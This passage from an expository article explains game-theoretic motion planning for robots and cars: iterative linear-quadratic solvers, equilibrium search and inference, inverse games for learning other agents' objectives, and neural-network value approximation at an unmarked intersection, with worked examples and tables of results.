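Suppose that the two approach each other along the middle of the corridor and choose only how far to move sideways. Let $y_1$ be the robot's offset in metres and $y_2$ the person's, both measured towards the robot's left. Each would like to stay near the middle and to keep a metre of clearance:

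$$J_i = y_i^2 + 4\,\max\big(0,\ 1 - |y_1 - y_2|\big)^2 .$$

At one equilibrium, the robot and the person each move 0.44 metres to their own left, leaving a gap of 0.89 metres, and each has a cost of 0.25. The other equilibrium is the mirror image, with both keeping right. If the robot keeps left while the person keeps right, they end up on the same side and meet head-on, at a cost of 4.20 each. As in the linear game, each plays a best response, but from a different equilibrium.

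### Solving the game by repeated approximation

Real players also choose speeds and headings, and a room may hold several people. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that can solve such games in a fraction of a second. The method replaces the nonlinear game with a series of linear-quadratic games. It starts with a rough policy for every player, which may be to do nothing, and then repeats five steps.

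1. **Roll out.** Run all the policies forward from the current state through the full nonlinear dynamics. This gives a reference trajectory with states $\hat x(t)$ and controls $\hat u_i(t)$.
2. **Linearise the dynamics.** Close to that trajectory, small deviations $\delta x = x - \hat x$ and $\delta u_i = u_i - \hat u_i$ approximately follow $\dot{\delta x} = A(t)\,\delta x + \sum_i B_i(t)\,\delta u_i$, where $A$ and $B_i$ contain the derivatives of the dynamics.
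3. **Approximate the costs.** Replace each player's running cost with a quadratic function that has the same value, slope and curvature along the trajectory.
4. **Solve the linear-quadratic game.** The coupled Riccati equations, solved backwards from the horizon, give a feedback Nash equilibrium of the approximate game.
5. **Update the policies.** Move part of the way towards that equilibrium, then roll out again.

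The new policies have the form

$$u_i = \hat u_i(t) - P_i(t)\,\delta x - \eta\,\alpha_i(t).$$

The gain $P_i$ determines how player $i$ reacts if the state drifts from the reference trajectory, while $\alpha_i$ shifts the trajectory itself. The step size $\eta$ lies between 0, where the players would repeat the old trajectory, and 1, where they would adopt the full solution of the approximate game. Full steps often make the method diverge because they move the players to places where the approximations no longer hold. The researchers found that a small fixed step, such as 0.01, usually works. When the trajectory stops changing, every $\alpha_i$ is zero.

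In the one-player version of this method, the planner can shorten any step that fails to lower its cost. The game version lacks this safeguard because the same step may lower one player's cost and raise another's. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore have no proof that their method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

The method also returns something weaker than a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Its final policies are an exact equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation. They usually resemble a local Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains from a small change of policy, but they may not be one because the approximation omits some of the ways one player's controls affect another's cost. Later papers call the result an approximate local equilibrium.

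In exchange, the method needs no grid of states. One test game had two cars and a pedestrian crossing an intersection, with 14 state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable would need $10^{28}$ points. The iterative method took less than 8 milliseconds per round and less than 0.25 seconds in total, on one thread of a 2017 laptop. According to *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), the computation grows linearly with the length of the game and with the cube of both the number of players and the number of state variables. Each new player adds state variables, so doubling the number of players can multiply the computation in each round by 64.

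A local method finds only one equilibrium at a time, and its starting point determines which. In the corridor example, a first guess that puts the robot slightly to the left leads to the solution in which both keep left. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by simulating three people who exchange places in a narrow hallway while trying to stay a metre apart. They started the solver from 500 random sets of policies. Six runs failed to converge, and the researchers replaced them. Nearly all the rest fell into three groups, in each of which one or more people accepted a slightly higher cost to make room. Five runs ended in outlying solutions where people came within half a metre of each other, so a plan can be unsafe even when the solver converges.

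The researchers also ran the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, as it crossed a room with two people in it. A motion-capture system tracked everyone. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.25 seconds, starting each time from its previous solution, which cut the solving time to under 50 milliseconds. When one person unexpectedly turned sharply right, the robot changed course and kept its distance. The demonstration shows the method is fast enough for a real robot, but it is weaker evidence of safety because it involved only two people and the robot assumed both would help avoid a collision.

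### Searching for a particular equilibrium

Naming a leader, as Stackelberg models do, would remove the ambiguity. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, object that a leader has to communicate its plan, and robots and people may struggle to explain their plans to each other. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, from November 2025, rejects Stackelberg models because they favour the leader. It keeps Nash equilibria and has the designer choose among them using a global cost, such as a weighted sum of the robots' own costs.

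The planner starts with a separate graph for each robot. Each point is a possible state, and each link is a motion the robot can physically make, usually lasting one second. An outer search builds joint paths for all the robots and extends the most promising ones first, judged by the global cost. An inner search then tests each joint path by holding the other robots' paths fixed and looking for a lower-cost path for one robot. If it finds one, the joint path is not an equilibrium, and the planner discards it along with all its extensions.

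The paper justifies discarding the extensions with a short proof that every initial part of an equilibrium path is itself an equilibrium. Suppose a robot could lower its cost over the first five steps and still arrive in the same state at the same time. It could then follow the rest of its original path at a lower total cost, so the full path could not have been an equilibrium. The paper concludes that the planner always finds the equilibrium with the lowest global cost.

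This guarantee covers only open-loop plans on the graph, and the researchers leave the extension to continuous motion for later work. The inner search compares only paths that reach the same end state in the same number of steps, so it cannot detect when a robot could do better by arriving sooner, which is an obvious reason to deviate. The outer search keeps only the best-scoring path it has found to each joint state, and the proof doesn't rule out that a worse-scoring path would have led to the best equilibrium.

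The search can nevertheless find solutions that a local method misses. In a narrow overtaking example, a local solver kept the car behind the other because its initial guess did, while the nested search found an equilibrium in which the car overtakes. At a four-way junction, the robot with the greater weight in the global cost crossed first. The planner therefore favours one robot, much as a Stackelberg model does, but the favoured robot's path must be a best response to the other's, while a Stackelberg leader's path need not be.

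Most two-robot problems took under five seconds to solve, but adding a third robot on an open map raised one solving time from 3.3 to 396 seconds. Building the graph for one of the overtaking scenarios took several hours, although a robot can reuse it. Compared with an older graph search by LaValle and Hutchinson, which keeps every candidate equilibrium at each joint state, the nested search was up to twice as fast on simple maps and 100 to 1,000 times as fast on dense ones.

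Robots that all use the same global cost will normally settle on the same equilibrium. When robots followed plans from different equilibria, most of the tested cases ended in collisions. In another test, every robot observed the others and replanned at each step, but each chose the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all of these scenarios still ended in a collision. A person in a corridor has no access to the robot's global cost, so the robot has to adapt to the person's choice.

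### Joining the equilibrium that people have chosen

Peters and colleagues designed a robot that infers from people's movements which equilibrium they have chosen. They assume that the people have already agreed on one, perhaps through cues too subtle for a robot to detect, and that the robot should recognise it and play its part. Inferring the equilibrium also lets the robot account for preferences missing from the cost functions, such as a local habit of keeping right.

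The robot first draws 50 random sets of initial policies and runs the iterative linear-quadratic method from each. Every solution becomes a hypothesis, called a particle, with the same initial weight. Every 0.1 seconds the robot updates each solution, uses it to predict the next state $\hat x$ and compares the prediction with the observed state $x$. It then multiplies the particle's weight by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{2 \times 0.1}\right).$$

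Suppose that in the corridor the prediction for keeping left has a squared error of 0.02 and the one for keeping right has a squared error of 0.10. The ratio of their weights then shifts towards keeping left by a factor of about 1.5 at each step. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, after five such steps, or half a second, keeping left has a probability of 88 per cent and keeping right 12 per cent. The robot merges particles that have converged to the same equilibrium and follows its own policy from the most likely one. It does not average the equilibria because averaging keeping left and keeping right would send it straight ahead.

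The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of players. Two players whose paths crossed had two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. With three players, the researchers found eight. In two of these, everyone circled the centre in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, as at a roundabout. These two had the lowest costs for all three players. In the other six, the players passed one at a time, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

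In 100 simulations with three players, Peters and colleagues compared predictions based on an inferred equilibrium with predictions based on a random one. Both were accurate at the start and end of the 10-second forecast, because the predictor knew everyone's current position and goal. In between, while the players settled who would pass whom, inferring the equilibrium significantly reduced the squared error. In another 100 simulations the robot took part, and all three players had lower costs when it aligned with the others' equilibrium than when it stuck to a random one. With five players, aligning reduced the robot's own cost even more, because a random choice was less likely to match the others' equilibrium.

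Updating a solution for three players took just under 2 milliseconds, so updating 50 particles takes roughly the full 0.1 seconds between steps. For five players, the researchers used 150 particles, and a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, even after the robot had eliminated many of them. That is far too slow for a robot moving through a crowd, although the calculation would be easy to spread over several processors.

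The experiments used simulated people, whose movements came from the same kind of game solver that the robot used. The results therefore show that the robot can recognise an equilibrium when people play one, but they do not show that real people play equilibria. The robot also cannot infer an equilibrium that none of its random starts produced. The method does not cover two players who each wait to learn from the other, because at least one side must already have chosen an equilibrium.

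### Inferring what people want

So far the robot has known everyone's goal and cost function. An inverse game removes this assumption. In an ordinary game, a solver takes the cost functions and finds an equilibrium. In an inverse game, it takes observed motion and looks for the cost functions whose equilibrium would best reproduce it. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, such as a goal or a preferred speed, $z^*(\theta)$ for the resulting equilibrium and $Y$ for the observations, the problem is

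$$\max_\theta\ p\big(Y \mid z^*(\theta)\big).$$

Here all the players respond to one another, whereas the inverse reinforcement learning in Sadigh's driving experiments fitted one driver's reward while holding the other cars' paths fixed. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) poses the problem for feedback equilibria and learns the cost weights with a neural network.

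Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, solve the inverse problem by gradient descent while the robot is moving. For this they need to know how the equilibrium shifts when $\theta$ changes. They collect all the players' optimality conditions into one system of equations, $F(z^*, \theta) = 0$, and differentiate it, as Sadigh's planner did with the optimality condition of a single driver:

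$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

Constraints such as speed limits need separate treatment. A variable held firmly at its limit stays there when $\theta$ changes slightly, so its derivative is zero.

In the corridor, suppose that the robot does not know how much the person cares about clearance. Replace the 4 in the person's cost with $\theta$, and let both keep left. Solving the two best-response equations gives

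$$y_2 = -\frac{\theta}{5 + \theta}, \qquad \frac{dy_2}{d\theta} = -\frac{5}{(5+\theta)^2}.$$

The robot starts with $\theta = 4$ and predicts the person will move aside by 0.444 metres, but they move only 0.375 metres. The negative slope means a smaller $\theta$ brings the predicted path closer to the middle, so the robot lowers its estimate. Repeated steps bring the estimate to $\theta = 3$, where the prediction is exact.

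The complete planner keeps a short record of recent observations, updates its estimate of $\theta$, solves the game with that estimate, executes the first control and repeats. Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated car merging onto a busy road, where the other drivers' preferred speeds and lanes were unknown. The table gives the number of collisions in 100 trials for each number of cars.

| Planner | 3 cars | 5 cars | 7 cars |
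|---|---|---|---|
| Infers objectives, including constraints | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Infers objectives, ignoring constraints | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Assumes initial speed and lane are the preferred ones | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Predicts constant velocity, without a game | 28 | 44 | 43 |

Most of the gain came from modelling the encounter as a game. Inference must account for constraints, because otherwise a car that slows to avoid a collision could look like one whose driver prefers to go slowly. Ignoring constraints raised the average error in the estimated parameters from 0.41–0.47 to 1.9–2.4. The two methods that inferred objectives did not differ significantly in the merging car's own cost.

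Each update of the full method took 0.08 seconds with three cars and 0.68 seconds with seven, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds. A neural network that helped with the estimation cut the seven-car time to 0.27 seconds but raised the number of collisions from one to three. The researchers also ran the method in real time on wheeled Jackal robots. As in the earlier experiments by Peters and colleagues, the simulated opponents played the kind of game the planner assumed.

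### When different aims produce the same motion

Observed motion does not always reveal a player's objective, however good the solver is. One reason is that multiplying a player's whole cost function by 10 changes none of their choices, so motion can reveal only the relative weights. A designer can fix this by setting one weight in advance.

A more troublesome ambiguity arises when a preference has no effect on the observed motion. Someone walking down the middle of an empty corridor moves the same way whatever their $\theta$, because the clearance term is zero. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* describes a similar case on a single-lane road. A driver who wants to go faster than the car in front has to slow down, so their desired speed could be anything above that car's speed. Likewise, a driver who has not yet reached an intersection may move the same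 way whether they plan to turn left or go straight.

In such cases the likelihood is nearly flat because many values of $\theta$ explain the data equally well. The gradient is then close to zero, so gradient descent returns a value near its starting point. Nothing in the output distinguishes this value from a reliable estimate, and a planner that treats it as certain may commit to a dangerous manoeuvre.

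The Bayesian method returns a distribution over objectives instead of a single estimate. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The first network turns observed motion into a distribution over a few abstract variables. The second turns samples of those variables into game parameters, which a game solver uses to predict a trajectory. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions match the recorded motion, with gradients passing through the solver as in Liu's method. The recordings don't need to be labeled with the agents' objectives.

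Training took about 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters. The trained networks can produce samples without solving any games, so drawing 1,000 possible objectives takes about 7 milliseconds.

The main test was an intersection where an oncoming car turned left or went straight with equal probability. The researchers ran 1,500 trials and counted a collision whenever the two cars came closer than they ever did when the ego car knew the oncoming car's goal. The table gives the collision rates for trials in which the oncoming car turned left.

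| Planner | Other car arrives first | Ego car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Plans for the most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate, started from a learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Random goal from the learned prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The planner in the last row ignored the other car's motion, yet it did about as well as the two maximum-likelihood planners. Before the other car entered the intersection, its motion contained little information about its goal, and by the time the estimate of that goal became accurate, the ego car had often committed to crossing. Planning for the whole distribution made the ego car slightly more cautious than necessary in a few trials where the other car went straight.

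Part of the Bayesian advantage comes from a reliable prior. The training encounters had the same mix of left turns and straight crossings as the test encounters. In a city where drivers behave differently, the prior could be wrong, and the posterior would stay close to it when the motion is uninformative.

The ego car can also use camera images, along with the other car's observed motion, to predict whether it will turn. In one simulation, cars that turned left were always blue and cars that went straight were always red, as a stand-in for turn signals. Adding the image lowered the collision rate from 1.57 per cent to zero when the other car turned left and arrived first. In a harder version, trucks could only go straight, but ordinary cars could go straight or turn left. The image lowered the collision rate from 1.73 to 0.58 per cent for left-turning cars, and it also reduced the ego car's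 unnecessary steering around trucks.

A robot that plans for a distribution must decide how long to keep several options open. Peters's doctoral dissertation, *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), describes contingency games, in which the robot estimates when its uncertainty will be resolved. Until then it follows one plan that suits every hypothesis, and afterwards it follows a separate plan for each. In the corridor, it might slow down for a second and then go left or right. The robot becomes too cautious if it assumes that it will learn nothing, and it commits too early if it ignores the uncertainty.

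Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, obtain a distribution without a neural network or repeated game solving. Their earlier set-theoretic method kept every opponent policy consistent with the data. The new one estimates objectives from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. In the one-variable linear game, let a player's running cost be $qx^2 + ru^2$ and its value function $px^2$. At equilibrium, the running cost must equal the rate at which the remaining cost falls, and the control must be a best response:

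$$qx^2 + ru^2 + 2px\dot x = 0, \qquad ru + px = 0 .$$

Both equations are linear in the unknowns $q$, $r$ and $p$. Suppose the observer sees $x = 1$, $u = -1$ and $\dot x = -1$, as at the Nash equilibrium for $a = 1$. With $r$ fixed at 1 to set the scale, the second equation gives $p = 1$ and the first then gives $q = 1$, which are the true values. Real data contain errors, so the method starts with a Gaussian distribution over the unknowns and updates it with a closed-form formula after each measurement, without needing to store past data. For nonlinear games, it represents the value function and the state cost as weighted sums of simple functions, which keeps the equations linear in the weights.

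In a simulated game with four state variables, the researchers estimated one player's objective from the first 30 samples, which covered 0.3 seconds. They then drew 10,000 possible objectives from the resulting distribution and used them to predict a 6-second trajectory, with an envelope around the predictions. They proved with 99 per cent confidence that another trajectory drawn from the same distribution would leave the envelope with a probability of at most 5.31 per cent. This bound covers only the model's own predictions, and the real player may leave the envelope much more often if they are not at a Nash equilibrium or the initial distribution is badly wrong. The method also requires measurements of the other player's controls, which a robot cannot observe directly when it meets a pedestrian.

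When a robot can't tell what a person's objective is by watching, it can act in a way that helps reveal it. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a leader chooses its controls so that a follower's movements would differ as much as possible between several candidate objectives. In simulations with TurtleBots, the leader identified the follower's objective faster than it did with random controls. This resembles the probing of distracted drivers and carries a similar risk. In the corridor, a robot could step towards a person to see how much room they want, but doing so would take away some of that room.

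## Two cars at an unmarked intersection: learning the equilibrium with neural networks

The robots in the previous section solved a new game every fraction of a second. A designer can instead solve the game once, for every state the players might reach, and store the answer in a neural network. During an encounter, the car only has to evaluate the network. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) does this for two cars at an intersection without signs or signals. The resulting controllers can make about 500 decisions a second, compared with about 20 for the iterative linear-quadratic method.

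Each car follows a fixed path, with position $d_i$ and speed $v_i$, and its driver chooses an acceleration $u_i$ between $-5$ and 10 metres per second squared. The game lasts three seconds. Each driver wants to use the pedals as little as possible and to end at about 18 metres per second:

$$J_i = \int_0^3 u_i^2\,dt + \big(v_i(3) - 18\big)^2 - 10^{-6}\,d_i(3).$$

The last term rewards progress, but it is tiny.

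The cars must also not collide. Driver $i$ counts it as a collision if their car is inside a certain stretch of road while the other car is in the crossing. This stretch is roughly the crossing itself for an aggressive driver, but begins two car widths earlier for a non-aggressive driver, who therefore keeps further back while the other car crosses. Here, each driver knows the other's type. The cars start 15 to 20 metres along their roads at 18 to 25 metres per second, so they often reach the crossing at about the same time.

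### Why the value function jumps

Suppose one car has stalled in the crossing and the other approaches at 20 metres per second. If the approaching car starts at least 58 metres away, it will not reach the crossing within three seconds, and its driver only needs to ease off slightly, at a cost of 1. The closer it starts, the harder the driver must brake. At 37.5 metres, only full braking for the whole three seconds keeps the car out. The cost is then 75 for braking and 169 for ending at 5 metres per second instead of 18, a total of 244. If it starts any closer, a collision is unavoidable and the cost is infinite.

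The value function therefore jumps from 244 to infinity at 37.5 metres. To keep the values finite, Zhang and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty of 10,000 per second spent in a collision in all but one of their methods. With a sharp-edged collision zone, a car that starts at 37 metres then has a cost of about 1,200, so the value still rises by almost 1,000 within half a metre. When both cars are moving, the location of this steep rise depends on their positions, their speeds and the time left.

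### What a small residual can miss

A physics-informed neural network is a network that a designer trains to satisfy a differential equation. Here its inputs are the state and the time, and its output is an estimate $\hat V_i$ of player $i$'s value. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so a program can substitute $\hat V_i$ into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and calculate the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold:

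$$r_i = \frac{\partial \hat V_i}{\partial t} + \min_{u_i}\big\{L_i + \nabla\hat V_i\cdot f\big\}.$$

Training reduces the average size of $r_i$ at randomly chosen states and times, along with the mismatch between $\hat V_i$ and the terminal cost at the end of the game. It needs no solved examples and no grid, so researchers hope it can avoid the curse of dimensionality.

Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain why this method fails at a cliff. Let a function $V(x)$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 satisfy

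$$\frac{dV}{dx} = \delta(x), \qquad V(1) = 0,$$

where $\delta$ is the delta function, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. The solution is $-1$ to the left of zero and 0 to the right. But a network that outputs 0 everywhere has the correct end value and a residual of zero at every point except $x = 0$, and a random sample has no chance of landing exactly there. The training program therefore registers a perfect score for a function that is wrong on half the interval.

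A spike of finite width is only a little easier to find. If it is 0.001 wide, 1,000 random points have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one inside it. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues noted in *Approximating Discontinuous Nash Equilibrial Values of Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2022) that the flat line would fail if training also fixed the value at the left end at $-1$. In a differential game, however, the designer knows the values only at the end of the game, and the network must work out the earlier ones from those. If it misses a cliff, its values on the far side will be wrong too.

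A small residual can mislead even when the value has no cliff. In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a zero-sum pursuit game with a known solution. The pursuer gains 0.2 units of distance per second, so it needs 2.5 seconds to close a gap of 0.5. A function that also falls to zero at some other point, as if the pursuer could catch the evader there too, satisfies the equation everywhere except along its creases, including at the false zero. Random samples almost never land on these creases. A standard type of network settled on false solutions of this kind in all 30 runs, while a network that also received the distance between the players as an input found the right solution in all 30.

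### Four remedies

One remedy is to show the network solved examples. For a given starting state, Pontryagin's principle turns the game into a set of ordinary differential equations:

$$\dot x = f, \qquad \dot\lambda_i = -\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x}, \qquad \lambda_i(T) = \frac{\partial K_i}{\partial x}, \qquad u_i = \arg\min_{u_i} H_i .$$

Here $\lambda_i$, the costate, is the slope of player $i$'s value, and $H_i$ is the Hamiltonian from the first section. The state is known at the start and the costate at the end, so a solver must find a path that fits both. Each solution gives the correct value and its slope at 31 moments along the path. Supervised training fits the network to these values and slopes.

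These examples are open-loop equilibria, but the network is supposed to learn a feedback equilibrium, and the two can differ in general-sum games. For two aggressive drivers who both start at 18 metres per second, Zhang and colleagues compared the open-loop values with those from a grid solver. The values were similar, and the differences shrank as the grid became finer. This supports using the examples at the intersection, but their other games were too large for the same check.

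The game can also have several equilibria, which differ in who goes first. The researchers started the solver from four guesses in which each car either brakes fully or accelerates fully throughout, and kept the solution with the best combined value. The network therefore learns one convention for who yields from these examples.

Hybrid training combines the examples with the residual. The network uses the examples to learn where the value changes abruptly, and the residual, which takes much less computation, to learn about states the examples do not cover. At the intersection, the hybrid method used 1,000 solved encounters and 60,000 random states, while the purely supervised method used 1,700 solved encounters. The hybrid method still depends on knowing where to find useful examples. Zhang and colleagues chose starting positions and speeds that often led to near-collisions.

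Gradual hardening needs no solved examples. Training starts with a gentle collision penalty spread over a wide area, so random samples can land where it applies. The program then sharpens the penalty in 50 steps, and at each step the network starts from the solution to a slightly easier problem.

The fourth remedy, the epigraph method, adds a state variable $z_i$ that acts as a cost budget. The budget shrinks as the player incurs running costs, so $\dot z_i = -L_i$, where $L_i$ no longer contains a collision penalty. A new function records the worse of two shortfalls:

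$$W_i(x, z_i, t) = \max\Big\{\max_{s\in[t,T]} c_i(x(s)),\ \ K_i(x(T)) - z_i(T)\Big\}.$$

Here $c_i$ measures how badly a state violates the safety constraint and is positive only in a collision. If $W_i \le 0$, the player stays safe and finishes within budget. The original value is the smallest starting budget for which $W_i \le 0$, or infinity if no budget is large enough.

In the stalled-car example, let $c_i$ be the distance in metres by which the car enters the crossing. With an ample budget, $W_i$ is 0 for a car that starts at 37.5 metres and 0.5 for one that starts at 37 metres. The sharp jump has become a gradual change, which a network can learn more easily, but the method adds a dimension. Zhang and colleagues extended this method from zero-sum to general-sum games and proved that $W_i$ solves a modified Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

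### What happened in simulation

For the intersection, the researchers gave each method a little over three hours of total computing time, except the epigraph method, which had ten hours and a more powerful processor. They then let the networks drive both cars from 600 random starting states and counted the collisions that the solved equilibria avoided.

They repeated the comparison on larger games. In one, two cars meet head-on on a narrow road and must steer around each other, so each car has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Including time, this game has nine dimensions, compared with five for the intersection. The other games were a double lane change, also with nine dimensions, and two drones avoiding each other, with 13. The table gives the collision rates, and those for the intersection are with two aggressive drivers.

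| Training method | Intersection | Narrow road | Lane change | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0% | 1.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised examples only | 1.67% | 2.17% | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| Gradual hardening | 0.67% | 95.2% | 23.0% | Not tested |
| Epigraph | 42.3% | 48.3% | 46.2% | Not tested |
| Residual only | 84.8% | 81.3% | 30.2% | 75.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the solved examples. On the narrow road, adding the residual reduced the number of collisions from 13 to 10 in 600 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the intersection, it reduced them from 10 to none. But when an aggressive driver met a non-aggressive one, the hybrid method had a collision rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for gradual hardening.

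Gradual hardening worked at the intersection but failed on the narrow road. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used the method to train networks on both games with a milder penalty. The networks matched the true values along a test path after 20,000 iterations per step at the intersection, but needed 110,000 on the narrow road. The method may therefore work in larger games with enough computing time, but the time needed rises quickly.

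### Accurate values, unsafe steering

The collision rates do not follow the errors in the learned values. With two aggressive drivers, the network trained on the residual alone had a lower average error than the one trained by gradual hardening (3.39 against 4.17), but the cars collided in 84.8 per cent of its runs, compared with 0.67 per cent for the other network.

The reason is that a car does not use the value directly. It uses the slope, because the slope shows whether more speed would raise or lower the remaining cost. At the intersection, the best acceleration is

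$$u_i = -\frac12\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial v_i},$$

cut off at $-5$ and 10. Suppose that a learned value is never wrong by more than 0.5, but the error ripples up and down once for every 0.25 metres per second of speed. The slope can then be wrong by 12.6 and the acceleration by 6.3 metres per second squared, enough to turn hard braking into acceleration. The measured errors in acceleration fit this explanation better than the errors in value. They averaged 0.96 metres per second squared for residual training, 0.34 for gradual hardening and 0.09 for the hybrid method.

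The epigraph method had the same problem. Its network classified starting states as safe or unsafe accurately, but its acceleration error averaged 0.85. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on solved examples that included the slopes, it became about as safe as the hybrid method. The hybrid method became less safe when they removed the slopes from its training.

The slope also depends on the network's activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its input. The results above are for tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. With ReLU, which has a sharp corner, the hybrid method's collision rate rose from 0 to 19.8 per cent at the intersection and from 1.67 to 65.2 per cent on the narrow road. A sine curve did as well as tanh on the narrow road, but led to collisions in 28.7 per cent of intersection runs.

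### Both cars follow the same solution

In all these tests, the learned policies controlled both cars. A collision rate of zero therefore shows only that the two policies are compatible, not that either would avoid a crash if the other driver braked late, kept accelerating or followed a different equilibrium. The training examples already determined who would yield in each situation, so the tests excluded the mismatch that caused crashes in earlier sections.

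A low collision rate also does not prove that the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The small acceleration errors suggest that the hybrid policies are close to one, at least along the paths that the solver found. A direct test would hold one car's policy fixed and search for a better policy for the other.

Zhang and colleagues state that their method provides no safety certificate. Existing programs can calculate every state a network-controlled system might reach, but only for small systems and small networks. One that the researchers cite used four layers of 20 neurons, while their own networks had three hidden layers of 64. As an alternative, they suggest using the network's output as a first guess for an online planner with conservative safety constraints.

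### One network for many kinds of driver

The 2023 method trains a separate solution for each pair of driver types. With five levels of aggressiveness there are 25 pairs, and a car that has to infer the other driver's type would need all of them. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2024), in *Pontryagin Neural Operator for Solving General-Sum Differential Games with Parametric State Constraints*, trained one model for all 25. It writes the value as a weighted sum:

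$$\hat V(x,t,\theta) = \sum_k b_k(\theta)\,\phi_k(x,t).$$

One network learns the functions $\phi_k$, which are the same for every pair of types. Another receives a map of the states that count as collisions for the types $\theta$ and returns the weights $b_k$.

This method also needs no solved examples. An additional network estimates the costates, and a program uses these estimates to simulate an encounter forwards in time. The program then calculates the costates backwards from the final state, using Pontryagin's equations. The two sets of costates would agree if the estimates were right, so training reduces the difference between them. This helps because a simulated path that crosses a collision zone picks up the penalty along the way. In the one-dimensional example, integrating from 1 back to $-1$ crosses the spike and captures the drop that isolated random points miss.

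The researchers trained the model on only the four most extreme pairs of types and tested it on all 25. After they excluded starting states with unavoidable collisions, its collision rate was at most 5.67 per cent for any pair. A hybrid model with the same structure reached 18.8 per cent, with the worst results for fairly aggressive types absent from its training data. The hybrid model also took longer, 37 hours compared with 27.

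In *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) returned to hybrid training for the narrow road, the lane change and the drones. On the narrow road, the drivers' types determined the distance they had to keep, from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. The hybrid model had fewer collisions than a purely supervised one with the same computing budget, including for types not used to train either model. However, it still needed solved equilibria. The researchers also did not compare it with their 2024 method, so it is unclear which works better in larger games. In *RA-PI-DeepONet*, Kokolakis, Varghese and colleagues (2026) used a similar structure for worst-case safety games and trained it on the residual alone.

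### Limiting what a player can gain by deviating

None of these methods shows how close a learned solution is to an equilibrium. *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games* (Adams, Cullen and Alpcan, 2026) gives a way to calculate this. It provides an $\varepsilon$-Nash guarantee, meaning that no player who deviates alone can lower its cost by more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that the learned values satisfy player $i$'s Hamilton-Jacobi equation to within $\delta_1$ at every state and time, and match its terminal cost to within $\delta_2$. If everyone follows the learned policies for a time $T$, the errors in the equation add up to at most $T\delta_1$, so player $i$'s cost is at most $\hat V_i + T\delta_1 + \delta_2$. If player $i$ alone deviates, its cost is at least $\hat V_i - T\delta_1 - \delta_2$, because its learned control already minimises the expression in its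 equation. The most it can gain is the difference between the two:

$$\varepsilon_i = 2T\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 .$$

The full formula has two more terms. One accounts for controls that are not exact minimisers, and the other for a small smoothing term that Adams and colleagues add to the equation because value functions often have kinks. They reduce the smoothing as training proceeds.

The bounds $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must hold everywhere in the chosen region, so random samples cannot establish them. The researchers use the verification program $\partial$-CROWN, which calculates limits on a network's output and slopes over whole regions. Checking whole regions would expose the failures described earlier. The flat line in the one-dimensional example has a very large residual at the spike, even if no sample lands there. In the pursuit game, a smooth network has a slope of zero at the bottom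 of a false valley, which leaves a residual of 1.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on a ten-second zero-sum chase in three dimensions. They obtained $\delta_1 = 0.023$ and $\delta_2 = 0.43$, so neither player could gain more than about 1.3 by deviating. For three pursuers and one evader, with 24 state variables, the bound was about 22. An estimate based on the average training error was only 0.059, so the learned policies may be much closer to equilibrium than the bound guarantees. That game had linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so the coupled Riccati equations would give its equilibrium, if one exists, without a neural network. The method can therefore run with many state variables, but this test does not show that it gives useful bounds in games that people cannot already solve.

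The guarantee also doesn't yet extend to collision constraints like the one at the intersection, which Adams and colleagues leave to future work. Even if it did, it would limit only what a driver could gain by deviating, not the harm to the other driver. For example, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel can cause a crash without gaining anything.

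## The same intersection when neither driver knows the other's type

In the previous tests at the unmarked intersection, each driver knew whether the other was aggressive. Real drivers have to judge this from how the other car moves in the last few seconds before they meet. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated part of their 2023 experiment with private types. They kept the value networks for each combination of types, which a driver now uses first to infer the other's type from its acceleration and then to choose its own acceleration.

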